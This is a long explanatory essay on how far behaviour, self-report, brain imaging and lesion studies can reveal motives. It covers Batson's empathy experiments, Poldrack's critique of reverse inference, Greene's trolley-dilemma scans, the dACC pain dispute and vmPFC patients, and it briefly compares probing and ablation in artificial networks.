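# What moral neuroscience can and cannot show about motives, and what follows for artificial neural networks

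## What is a motive, and why is behaviour not enough to identify it?

Moral neuroscience is the study of how the brain contributes to moral judgement, feeling and conduct. Its researchers work with people who have brain damage, people who have psychopathy (a personality construct marked by callousness, shallow feeling and antisocial conduct), and healthy volunteers who make moral choices in a scanner. Much of the work aims to explain why people act well or badly. Researchers now ask a similar question about artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind today's language models. Such a network consists of many simple numerical units joined by connections whose strengths come from training, and researchers can record and alter all the units and connections. Researchers in both fields hope that looking inside will reveal something about motives that they cannot learn from behaviour.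 How much they can gain depends on what a motive is and how much behaviour alone can reveal about it.

### Motives and their neighbours

The standard example is a merchant in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) who charges everyone the same fixed price, including children. He may do this because he thinks it right, because he is fond of his customers, or because his business depends on it. Kant remarks that fair service is not enough to make us believe that the merchant acted from honesty. Kant then concludes that the merchant acted from self-interest, but he can be sure of this only because he invented the merchant, since the fixed price does not establish self-interest either.

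Modern retellings of the example use correct change instead of a fixed price. The philosopher Velleman contrasts a shopkeeper who gives correct change to attract more customers with one who would prefer to shortchange people but refrains only because it is forbidden. A customer who counts her change cannot tell which of the two served her.

These shopkeepers differ in their motive, the state that moves an agent towards a goal and explains why it acted. They have the same intention, since an intention is a plan to do a particular thing and both plan to give the correct change. A motive is also narrower than a cause. Good lighting and a till that does the sums help to bring about correct change, but neither is a state of wanting something. A stated reason is the explanation an agent offers, and a sign above the counter about honest dealing may or may not describe what moves the shopkeeper.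 A character trait is a standing tendency, and a person can have a motive to act against it. For example, a habitual cheat can give correct change one afternoon because an inspector is in the shop.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes how a desire and a belief can together produce a further desire. The shopkeeper wants a good income, believes that fair dealing brings customers, and so comes to want to give correct change. That last desire is instrumental, meaning he has it only because he thinks satisfying it will get him something else he wants. Not every desire can be instrumental, or the chain of desires would go on forever or turn in a circle. The desires at the start of the chain, for things wanted for their own sake, are called ultimate desires.

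Philosophers use this distinction to state the dispute between egoism and altruism. Egoists hold that all ultimate desires are self-interested, while defenders of altruism hold that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for another person's well-being. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, classify a motive by its ultimate goal, so a gift that does a lot of good can still be egoistic. Biologists use "altruism" differently, for behaviour that lowers an organism's own reproductive fitness and raises another's, so even an organism without a mind can be altruistic in that sense. A motive can also be neither egoistic nor altruistic, as with Velleman's dutiful shopkeeper, who wants to do what is right rather than to benefit himself or his customers.

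Motives matter in practice because people who act alike now may act differently later. Kant held that motives other than duty produce right actions only now and then. Weiß, Iotzov and colleagues (2022) similarly claim in *The bright and dark sides of egoism* that a person who helps for a reward, or to end her own distress, will stop when the reward or the distress is gone, while a person who helps from compassion will continue until the other person is all right. Predicting how someone will act in new circumstances therefore requires knowing their motive as well as their past actions.

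### What people report about themselves

Asking people about their motives gives weak evidence, because they may not know what their motives are and because, as Weiß and colleagues note, they adjust their answers to sound good.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the classic case that people can be ignorant of what causes their behaviour. It reviews experiments in which the experimenters had arranged what altered the subjects' behaviour, and so could compare the actual cause with the subjects' own explanations. In one, run by Nisbett and a colleague, people took electric shocks of steadily rising strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, which are the symptoms that shocks produce. The experimenters expected this group to blame the pill for their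 symptoms and so to tolerate more current, and the group did accept four times as much. Yet only 3 of the 12 people interviewed reported having blamed the pill. A typical subject suggested that he had perhaps got used to shocks from building radios as a boy.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The difficult solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned his hint under persistent questioning. Some subjects had earlier seen a different hint, a weight twirled on a cord, which Maier knew to be useless. All of these subjects credited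 the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped them.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause such responses, not by remembering what went on in their minds. On this view, their explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, so even a correct explanation is not evidence that they had access to their own mental processes.

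Maier's result bears on motives only indirectly, because a swinging cord is a cause and not a motive. Other studies in the review bear on motives more directly. In one, the experimenters gave people either a good reason or a flimsy one for repeating a task under shock. Those with the flimsy reason learned faster and had weaker skin responses to the shocks, as if the shocks troubled them less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the investigators behind studies of this type to ask how closely reports correlated with behaviour. Only three could still supply the figures, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero.

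*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) disputes these conclusions. It calls the review selective and incomplete, and argues that demand characteristics (cues about what an experimenter expects to hear) undermine Nisbett and Wilson's data. The people in the pill study may also have failed to report blaming the pill because they never blamed it, in which case the psychologists' theory was wrong. Nisbett and Wilson fairly reply that, whatever the subjects were thinking, the instructions about the pill caused the difference, and the subjects left the pill out of their explanations. The evidence shows that a sincere and fluent explanation can be wrong, and that the risk is greatest when few people would think of the true cause, but it falls well short of showing that self-reports are worthless.

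### Changing the situation

Observers can distinguish motives better by changing the circumstances. If Velleman's shopkeepers served a traveller who did not know the coinage and would leave town within the hour, the one who wants more customers would have little to gain from giving correct change, while the dutiful one would have the same reason as before. Weiß and colleagues describe a real case of this method, in which Ariely and colleagues paid some people for donating to charity. Payment increased donations made in private and reduced those made in public. A wish to look generous would explain that difference, but a wish to benefit the charity would not, since a donation is worth the same to the charity either way.

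The best-known programme of this kind is the social psychologist Daniel Batson's. He began from the finding that people who feel sympathy and tenderness for someone in need, a response he called empathy, are more likely to help. An egoist could say that they help because watching another person suffer is unpleasant and helping ends the unpleasantness. If that is their only motive, they should help less when they have an easier way to get relief, such as walking out.

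Batson, Duncan and colleagues (1981), in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?*, tested this on 44 female students. Each student watched a recording that she believed was a live broadcast. It showed another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while performing a task. Elaine, who was a confederate, seemed to find the shocks very uncomfortable and said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to them. The experimenter then asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

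The experimenters told some observers that if they declined, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they would be free to go. To raise or lower empathy, they also gave each observer a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with answers either very similar to the observer's own or very different.

Crossing the two variations gives four groups, and the rival explanations make different predictions only for the empathic observer who can easily leave. She should leave if she wants relief from her own distress. But if she wants Elaine's suffering to end, leaving would not achieve that, so she should help as readily as if she had to stay. Both explanations allow for more help from an observer with little empathy when she would otherwise have to keep watching, and both predict plenty of help from an empathic observer who cannot easily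 leave.

The empathic observers who were free to go still helped. Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments in all, using different ways of making escape easy and a second kind of need. In all but one, an easy exit reduced helping among people with little empathy but not among people with much. In the exception, the experimenters deliberately told subjects that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels, and even the empathic subjects helped less when they could leave easily. The experimenters had expected this because they reasoned that fear of severe pain can outweigh a real wish to help. That reasoning is sensible, but it means that a failure to help is only weak evidence against an altruistic motive.

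The original experiment was small, with eleven people in each group if the groups were equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, as some reassurance, a preregistered 2018 study by McAuliffe and colleagues, which had 680 online participants and clearly confirmed the link between empathy and helping. This settles the more modest claim that the link exists, but egoists never needed to deny it, because they dispute what motivates the helping.

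### How egoists have replied

One reply is that an empathic observer may expect the memory of Elaine to trouble her even after she leaves the room. Only helping would then bring relief, so the egoistic explanation would fit the results as well as the altruistic one. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people believed they could put the victim out of mind. Empathy was still associated with helping when people expected to forget easily.

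Egoists can also explain why sympathy leads people to help by appealing to fear of disapproval, since people may expect harsher judgement for ignoring someone who arouses their sympathy. Fultz, Batson and others tested this by giving subjects notes from a lonely student, "Janet Arnold", and then a chance to befriend her. For half of the subjects, sealed envelopes and promises of anonymity ensured that nobody would know if they refused. The other half understood that both Janet and the experimenter would know. In both conditions, subjects who had tried to imagine Janet's feelings offered her more time than subjects who had read the notes objectively. But many people believe that a supernatural being watches what they do and punishes some of it, so they might fear punishment even when no other person would know they had refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the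 egoistic explanations that nobody has yet ruled out.

A more radical challenge is that empathy blurs the boundary between oneself and the other person, so that in helping her one is in a sense helping oneself. Cialdini and colleagues measured this merging by asking people to choose between pairs of more or less overlapping circles and to rate how far they would use the word "we". The challenge requires a person to believe that she and the other are literally one individual, and neither answer indicates that. A woman who feels close to Elaine still knows that somebody else is getting the shocks, so in helping Elaine she isn't looking after herself in the way she would be if she were saving for her own old age.

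Even ruling out every egoistic explanation would not show that helping is altruistic. A person may help because she has an ultimate desire to uphold a principle of fairness or to follow a norm of her culture. Gęsiarz and Crockett have proposed that some helping comes from habit or inherited response patterns and involves no ultimate desire. Batson tentatively defended his conclusion by eliminating the known egoistic alternatives, but this argument depends on having considered every plausible alternative, and researchers are still proposing new ones.

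The replies about memory and God apply more generally, because changing a situation changes behaviour only through what the agent believes about it. The escape experiments separate two motives only if subjects expect to feel better once they leave, and the secrecy experiment does so only if subjects think nobody knows. A behavioural test of a motive is therefore always also a test of some belief, and an experimenter who is mistaken about the belief will infer the wrong motive. Good experiments reduce this uncertainty. Batson's reduced it enough that relief from the sight of suffering is now a poor explanation of why his empathic subjects helped.

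### From one act to a disposition, and from behaviour to the inside

Batson's results concern what moved people on one occasion. The experimenters decided which observers would think of Elaine as similar to themselves, so the empathic group did not consist of kinder people. Many of the same students would presumably have gone home if they had seen the other questionnaire. Evidence about a single act, whether from behaviour or a brain scan, cannot show that someone has a standing disposition to care about others. An investigator would need to find the same motive on many occasions, including when helping requires a sacrifice and when little in the situation stirs sympathy.

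Researchers use roughly comparable methods to gather internal evidence from brains and artificial networks. They can record a working brain, most often with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which estimates local activity from changes in blood oxygen. In an artificial network, they can read the activations, the numerical states of the units while the network processes an input. They often do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect some property in those numbers. Inferring a mental state from such readings is called reverse inference, and it is harder than it looks.

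A lesion, which is damage to part of the brain from injury, illness or surgery, gives evidence of what that part contributes. The counterpart in a network is ablation, in which researchers remove or blank out some of the activity and see what changes. Researchers can also stimulate a brain region with electric current or magnetic pulses, or steer a network by adding a chosen pattern of numbers (a "direction") to its activations to change what it does. Recordings and probes show which states accompany an act, but lesions, ablation, stimulation and steering give more direct evidence of what produces it because they change something inside the brain or network.

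Two students might both have agreed to replace Elaine when the alternative was to watch eight more trials, one out of sympathy and the other to avoid having to watch. They would have behaved in the same way, and each might sincerely have given the same explanation. To distinguish their motives, internal evidence would have to reveal a difference between the students, and we would need grounds for thinking that it was a difference in motive rather than in something that merely tends to occur alongside the motive.

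## Can a mental state be inferred from brain activity?

Suppose one of Batson's observers had been in a scanner when she agreed to take Elaine's place, and the scan showed strong activity in a region that other researchers had found active in distressed people. Concluding from the scan that she was distressed, and perhaps that she helped in order to feel better, would be a reverse inference. The psychologist Russell Poldrack explained in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006) why such inferences are weaker than they look and how to estimate their strength.

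### What activity in one region is worth

Poldrack laid out the reasoning in three steps. A researcher finds that brain area Z is active during a task. Earlier studies found Z active when people were apparently engaged in mental process X. The researcher concludes that the task engages X. This argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Even if Z is active whenever X occurs, activity in Z does not prove that X is occurring, just as a wet street does not prove that it has rained. The argument would be valid if Z were active only when X occurred, but brain areas typically take part in many processes.

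Poldrack found this reasoning in nearly every imaging paper, including his own, and two of his examples concern motivation. In one, researchers scanned people who could punish others for defecting in an economic exchange. The dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, was active when they punished effectively, and the researchers inferred that such punishment is rewarding. In the other, mother rats showed more activity in the striatum while their pups suckled than when the mothers received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine. Both conclusions may be true, but the finding that rewards activate the striatum does not establish them, because other things may activate it too. Better measurement would not solve this problem, even if it eliminated false positives like the apparent brain activity in a well-known scan of a dead salmon.

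An invalid argument can still provide evidence. Poldrack therefore restated reverse inference using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The theorem is simplest when written with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of X after the scan = odds of X before the scan × P(Z active, given X) ÷ P(Z active, given no X)

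The ratio of the last two terms is the selectivity of area Z, which is how much more often Z is active when X is present than when X is absent. This ratio is also the Bayes factor, the number we multiply the prior odds of X by once we know Z is active.

Poldrack estimated this number for a familiar case, the inference from activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, to the use of language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity inside a cube 20 mm wide. Of the 869 comparisons that involved language, 166 (19.1 per cent) showed activity in the cube. Of the 2,353 that did not involve language, 199 (8.5 per cent) showed activity there. Dividing 19.1 by 8.5 gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. Someone who gave language a probability of 0.5 beforehand should therefore raise it to 0.69 on seeing activity in the cube.

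By a convention that statisticians trace to Harold Jeffreys, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong. So activity in one of the best-known language areas of the brain is only weak evidence that a person is using language. A lack of activity there is even weaker evidence that they are not. On the same counts, it multiplies the odds of language use by 0.88, lowering a probability of 0.5 only to 0.47, because four-fifths of the language comparisons also showed no activity in the cube.

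A starting probability of 0.5 is also high, because researchers mostly resort to reverse inference when they did not design the task to engage the process in question, and so have less reason to expect it. A starting probability of 0.1 rises to only 0.20. The result also depends on the size of the region, and Poldrack repeated his search with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The table applies his Bayes factors to both starting probabilities.

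| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Probability of language, starting from 0.5 | Probability of language, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.63 | 0.16 |

Smaller regions are more selective, but researchers who write "Broca's area" often mean a region with roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube, so the Bayes factor for their inferences is probably around 2. Even with the smallest cube, someone who starts with a 0.1 probability that the task involves language should still think it probably does not.

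### Emotion in moral judgement

One of the most influential studies in moral psychology, published by Joshua Greene and colleagues in 2001, depends on a reverse inference. According to Quinlan and Cohen's *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025), Greene's team wanted to explain why people respond differently to two similar dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into the train's path. Either act would kill one person and save five, but people approve of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man. Greene's team proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a strong emotional reaction, while the thought of pulling a lever does not.

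One team scanned people who were judging "personal" dilemmas, like the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, like the switch. The personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and the angular gyrus, areas that researchers at the time associated with emotion. The impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in frontal and parietal areas associated with working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind briefly. The team concluded that judging personal dilemmas engages emotion more than judging impersonal ones.

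They also had evidence from response times. If people have to overcome an emotional reaction before they can approve of pushing the man, approving should take longer than disapproving. It did in personal dilemmas, while in impersonal dilemmas disapproving took longer. Poldrack cites this as an example of how to strengthen a reverse inference, because behavioural evidence that people feel a conflict raises the probability of emotion before anyone looks at the scan.

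In this case, most of the confidence comes from sources other than the scan. Almost anyone would believe without a scan that the footbridge dilemma is more upsetting than the switch dilemma. Suppose a reader is already 80 per cent sure of this, and the regions in question are as selective for emotion as Broca's area is for language. The scan should then raise her confidence to 90 per cent.

The regions may well be less selective than that. Neuroscientists now discuss several of them as parts of the default mode network, which tends to be most active when people are not busy with an outside task. Quinlan and Cohen cite a study in which activity in this network depended on how much detail people had in mind, not on the emotional tone of the experience. Personal dilemmas might therefore activate these regions because people picture them in more detail. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, May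 questions whether emotion and reasoning are separate enough to support such an inference. For example, neuroscientists have traditionally linked the amygdala with fear, but it also helps to assess whether things in general are valuable or threatening, which people need to do in order to reason. If May is right, activity in an "emotional" region does not show that a person was feeling instead of reasoning.

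Another limitation of the 2001 study is that it compared dilemmas, not answers. It could suggest that the footbridge dilemma upsets people, but not that being upset leads them to say no. In 2004 Greene and colleagues compared answers. By then they held a dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional process tends to condemn harmful acts while slower reasoning tends to favour saving the greater number. They looked at difficult personal dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. When people approved of the killing, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (on the upper outer side of the frontal lobes), which the team associated with abstract reasoning and self-control. The anterior cingulate, which the team took to detect conflict between the two processes, was also more active during difficult dilemmas than easy ones.

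The theory also predicts more activity in emotional areas when people reject the killing, but according to Quinlan and Cohen, the 2004 study did not report this. Activity in the posterior cingulate, a supposedly emotional area, predicted approval instead. Greene's team accepted that this counted against any simple pairing of approval with reasoning and refusal with emotion, but they kept the theory. Quinlan and Cohen object that a theory this flexible can fit almost any pattern of brain activity.

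The evidence from response times has also weakened. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data dilemma by dilemma and found that a few cases, in which almost nobody approved of the act, produced the effect. Without those cases, people were slower to judge personal dilemmas whichever answer they gave. Greene largely accepted the criticism, but replied that the important distinction was now between two types of judgement rather than two types of dilemma. He cited a 2008 experiment in which people judged dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The extra task slowed them only when they approved of sacrificing one person for several, as the theory predicts. But it did not make approval less common, and Tinghög and colleagues later found that neither a distracting task nor time pressure changed the answers of more than 1,400 people.

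Bago and De Neys tested the order of the two processes by asking people for an immediate answer and then a considered one. Nearly nine in ten of the people who ended up approving had approved from the start. If approval required slow reasoning to overrule a quick emotional refusal, most of them would have refused at first. In a meta-analysis of response times, Baron and Gürçay likewise found no convincing sign of a fast refusal that slower reasoning sometimes overrides. These results seriously weaken the claim that emotional refusals come first and reasoned approvals come later, so the behavioural evidence that once made the reverse inference more credible now does little to support it. The theory still has other support, including studies of patients with frontal damage.

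Quinlan and Cohen also object to how researchers classify the answers. They argue that researchers who call approval "utilitarian" and refusal "deontological" (based on duties and prohibitions) assume that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same answer, and that people never make mistakes in applying it. An even split over the switch dilemma could mean that half the subjects reasoned in each way, or that everybody guessed. Some researchers have responded to such worries with statistical models that estimate the two inclinations separately. Quinlan and Cohen reply that these models still depend on assumptions about which answer each inclination favours.

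This objection is too demanding, since an answer can be evidence of how someone reasoned without proving it, just as activity in Broca's area is some evidence of language. The classification would be useful if people who weigh consequences approve of pushing the man more often than people who do not. But someone would have to measure how much more often, and Quinlan and Cohen say that researchers apply the classification without testing it. Their charge that nothing could falsify the theory is harder to accept, because they also report that several of its predictions have failed. They favour a single-process theory, which Cohen helped to develop. According to this theory, people compare how much they value each option and have a bias towards inaction when saving lives means pushing someone.

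### Repairs to the inference

Critics and defenders of reverse inference have proposed several ways to improve on it. One, from *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (Henson, 2006), is to use scans to choose between theories instead of to identify mental states. For example, one theory may imply that two conditions involve different processes while a rival theory implies that they do not. Distinct patterns of brain activity in the two conditions would then support the first theory, even if nobody knows what the active regions do.

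Henson's example comes from research on memory. Psychologists disagree about whether people recognise a word from a list by the strength of a single memory signal or by two processes, recollecting details and merely finding the word familiar. Henson and colleagues scanned 11 volunteers, who labelled the words they recognised as either "remembered" or just "known". The posterior cingulate was more active for remembered words, and a region of the right frontal lobe was more active for known words. This crossed pattern suggests two processes, but a single process might also produce it by exciting one region while suppressing the other. Henson therefore also requires both regions to respond in the same direction, compared with a baseline, in at least one condition. In his study, both were more active for recognised words than for new ones. He also has to assume that a single process does not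 use different regions in different conditions of the same experiment.

In a follow-up experiment, volunteers rated their confidence, and the right frontal region was most active for uncertain answers, whether the word was old or new. The activity seemed to reflect people checking their memories, so a single memory signal plus a checking process could explain the results after all. Forward inference can count against a particular theory, but a new theory may always fit the same data. If Batson's observers had been scanned, the results might have shown that those with much empathy and those with little helped through different processes. That would count against the egoist theory that they all wanted relief and differed only in how badly they wanted it, but it would not show that either process was aimed at Elaine's welfare.

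Other proposals keep Poldrack's calculation but change its inputs. Poldrack noted that the starting probability should be the probability that a process occurs in the task being studied, and the psychologist Florian Hutzler has defended reverse inference along these lines. Suppose that a region responds to both pain and faces. Its activity is ambiguous in general, but it is better evidence of pain in an experiment where nobody sees a face. Researchers can choose tasks with this in mind, but they need to know which processes a task might engage, and they disagree about which ones moral dilemmas engage.

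The philosopher Edouard Machery suggests comparing how well two rival hypotheses predict the brain activity. If a region is active in 60 per cent of tasks that involve process A and in 20 per cent of those that involve process B, its activity favours A over B by three to one. This holds even if a hundred other processes also activate the region, so a region that is not very selective can still help us decide between two hypotheses. But the comparison cannot test a third hypothesis that nobody has considered, and Batson's case for altruism has the same weakness.

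Researchers can also use activity from more than one region. Poldrack suggested in 2006 that networks of regions might be more selective than single regions, and in 2011 he described newer methods for formally testing what imaging data can predict. In decoding, researchers train a program on scans labelled with a mental state or task, then test whether it labels new scans correctly. Because the program can use a pattern across many regions, it may succeed where no single region is selective. *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* presents decoding as a possible foundation for reverse inference, since the standard comparison of two conditions gives no evidence that activity is specific to the process under study.

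Decoding measures the strength of the inference, but it is still reverse inference. *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* gives the example of a pattern that appears when people report anxiety. The pattern shows that a person is anxious only if other mental states do not produce it. A decoder trained to distinguish anxiety from calm might respond just as strongly to excitement if its training scans included no excited people. Most decoders cover only a few states or tasks, and *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* reports little evidence that they work at new research sites, with new experimental designs or on different populations. Ruling out more alternatives requires combining many studies. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) notes that different mental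 processes often produce overlapping patterns of activity.

### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

Inferring a mental state from brain activity can still go badly wrong when researchers have thousands of studies to draw on, as a dispute over the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) shows. The dACC lies on the inner surface of the brain, above the band of fibres that joins its two halves. Researchers have linked it to pain, to the control of thought and action, to the detection of conflict, and to salience, which is how strongly something attracts attention. Its function also matters for social motives. In 2003 Eisenberger, Lieberman and a colleague reported dACC activity in people experiencing social exclusion, and inferred that the pain of rejection shares mechanisms with physical pain.

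Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, tried to settle the function of this region (the dACC) with Neurosynth, an automated database that then covered 10,903 imaging studies. Neurosynth matches the brain locations that articles report with the words they use often. Lieberman and Eisenberger first confirmed that many kinds of task activate the dACC. They call this forward inference, meaning the probability of activity given a process, whereas Henson uses the term for a different method. They then reversed the question by testing how well activity at eight points in the region predicts particular words. It reliably predicted "pain" at seven points, "conflict" at only one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. They concluded that pain is the best interpretation of dACC activity.

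Tal Yarkoni (2015), in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, agreed that the region is associated with pain but denied that it is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected that Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked words by Z-scores. A Z-score measures how strong the evidence is that an association exists, not how strong the association is. Yarkoni compared their reasoning to calling antidepressants the only effective treatment for depression because a drug trial with 3,000 patients produced a smaller p-value than a therapy trial with 100. When he ranked words by the strength of the association, "pain" did not come first at most points in the region. At one point, "experiencing" scored 86 per cent, "pain" 82 per cent and "empathic" 81 per cent. Lieberman and Eisenberger had also focused on comparing pain with three other groups of terms, which left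 out other proposed functions, such as learning the value of things.

Even these percentages overstate the strength of the inference, because Neurosynth calculates them as if every word had a starting probability of 50 per cent. "Pain" occurs in only about 3.5 per cent of the studies. A rise from 50 to 82 per cent corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 4.6, which raises 3.5 per cent only to about 14 per cent. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni (2015) reports that with the true frequency, most points in the dACC give a probability of pain no higher than 10 per cent. "Motor" occurs in about 18 per cent of studies, so someone guessing a study's subject from dACC activity would do better to guess movement than pain. Lieberman and Eisenberger replied that by selectivity they had meant only that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other processes of interest do. This weaker claim is easier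 to defend, but it does not allow anyone to infer pain from a scan.

In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas, Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues checked the topics by hand. They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near one of Lieberman and Eisenberger's points and found that 12 per cent were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* compares this with the group's figures for attention (19 per cent), emotion (12 per cent), memory (12 per cent) and language (8 per cent). Wager and colleagues add that only a small minority of neurons in the dACC respond to pain.

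Defenders of the pain account replied that a simple count favours popular topics. Neurosynth contains up to five times as many studies for cognitive terms as for pain terms, so studies of cognition could dominate the count even if they rarely reported dACC activity. The defenders corrected for this imbalance and calculated that 34 per cent of the expected activity would come from pain studies and 7 per cent from studies of the leading cognitive term.

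The reply is reasonable, but it answers a different question. The correction shows how strongly dACC activity favours pain over the cognitive terms, which is a comparison of likelihoods like Machery's, whereas the uncorrected count estimates the probability that a study with dACC activity is about pain. To interpret a new scan, a researcher needs both the strength of the evidence and a starting probability that suits the person in the scanner. Neither 50 per cent nor 3.5 per cent is likely to be right, because how often researchers publish on pain does not show how often people feel it. If the task involves only looking at pictures, Yarkoni suggests starting at perhaps 1 per cent, and then no pattern of activity would make pain probable. So dACC activity in someone who has suffered rejection is poor evidence of pain unless there are other grounds for expecting it. Yarkoni also found no significant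 association with pain at the location the 2003 study reported.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers on both sides of the cingulate dispute relied on labels for what the people in the scanner were thinking or feeling. Neurosynth's labels are words from articles, and the word "pain" can appear often in an article that doesn't report on anyone in pain. Wager and colleagues note that "salience" has several meanings. Lieberman and Eisenberger acknowledge that their inference concerns the words in articles and not particular psychological states, so they showed only which words tend to accompany dACC activity.

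People who compile databases can label studies by hand, but they still have to choose the categories. BrainMap, the source of Poldrack's figures on Broca's area, sorted studies of thinking into broad groups such as attention, memory and reasoning. Poldrack doubted that such coarse categories match how the mind is organised. He wanted cognitive scientists to agree on a detailed catalogue of mental processes, as biologists have done for the functions of genes. Without one, low selectivity is hard to interpret. A region may seem to respond to many unrelated processes because it does, or because it performs one operation that several of psychologists' categories share but that they haven't named.

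The labels in moral psychology are no more reliable. Kahane and Shackel asked five professional philosophers to classify a widely used set of dilemmas adapted from Greene's. The philosophers judged that only 48 per cent of the personal dilemmas and 45 per cent of the impersonal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. A decoder trained on answers to the whole set might predict very accurately who will approve of an act, but it would often be wrong to call what it detects utilitarian reasoning.

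Motives are harder to label than pain. An experimenter can apply heat to people's skin and be fairly sure that it hurts, whereas no procedure produces an altruistic motive with the same certainty. Batson's questionnaires made some observers more empathic, but he and the egoists disagree about whether those observers then wanted to help Elaine for her own sake. If researchers labelled those observers "altruistic" and trained a decoder on their scans, it could learn to identify similar observers very accurately. An egoist could accept all its results and still say that it had learned to detect a self-interested motive.

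## What does ventromedial prefrontal damage show about moral motivation?

Studies of people with brain damage can provide more direct evidence than scans. Most of what researchers have learned about moral conduct from such studies comes from people with lesions of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. These patients interest philosophers as well as neurologists because many of them seem to know what they ought to do but fail to do it.

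### Knowledge without conduct

The patient known as EVR was the comptroller of a home-building firm, married with two children. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour, and the operation damaged his vmPFC on both sides. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised, and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture. His long marriage ended, he began a short-lived relationship with a disreputable partner, and he finally had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning.

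Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who published the case in 1985, called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy". They contrasted him with people who have psychopathy from childhood and never learn acceptable behaviour, whereas EVR had learned it and practised it for most of his life (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019, *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*). But the label suggests someone who preys on others, and EVR's decisions hurt him at least as much as anyone else, so it is not obvious that he had lost his moral motives in particular.

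Writers often compare EVR with Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived when an iron rod passed through his skull in 1848, but Gage's case is much weaker evidence. His doctor, John Harlow, reported that Gage stopped caring about his obligations and other people's feelings. Nearly everything we know about Gage's character comes from a few pages by Harlow, who published his fullest account in 1868, after Gage's death. The historian Malcolm Macmillan has shown that later writers embellished the story, and that Gage worked steadily for years as a stagecoach driver in Chile. Nobody gave Gage psychological tests, and researchers have had to estimate the extent of his brain damage from his skull.

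In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio asked EVR to think of solutions to hypothetical social problems, predict the consequences of actions and reason about moral dilemmas, and he performed normally. In Damasio's later account, EVR came up with plenty of sensible options at one session and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

A year earlier, Damasio, Tranel and Damasio had shown people emotionally charged pictures, such as scenes of mutilation, and measured their skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes a person sweat slightly. Patients with vmPFC damage responded much less than healthy people and people with damage elsewhere in the brain, although they still reacted to a sudden loud noise. Damasio's group concluded that these patients know what is at stake in a situation but do not feel it, and that this is why they act badly.

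Damage in early childhood has different effects. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like EVR, they behaved badly despite fairly normal intelligence, but unlike him they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning, where they thought mostly about avoiding punishment. Schneider and Koenigs cite a later study in which people with early damage approved of plainly self-serving violence that people with adult damage rejected. The vmPFC may therefore help people acquire moral knowledge that they can keep if it is damaged later. However, a child who is expelled from school for bad behavior also misses some of the ordinary ways of learning right from wrong, so the lesion may have impaired moral learning only indirectly.

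### How the patients judge dilemmas

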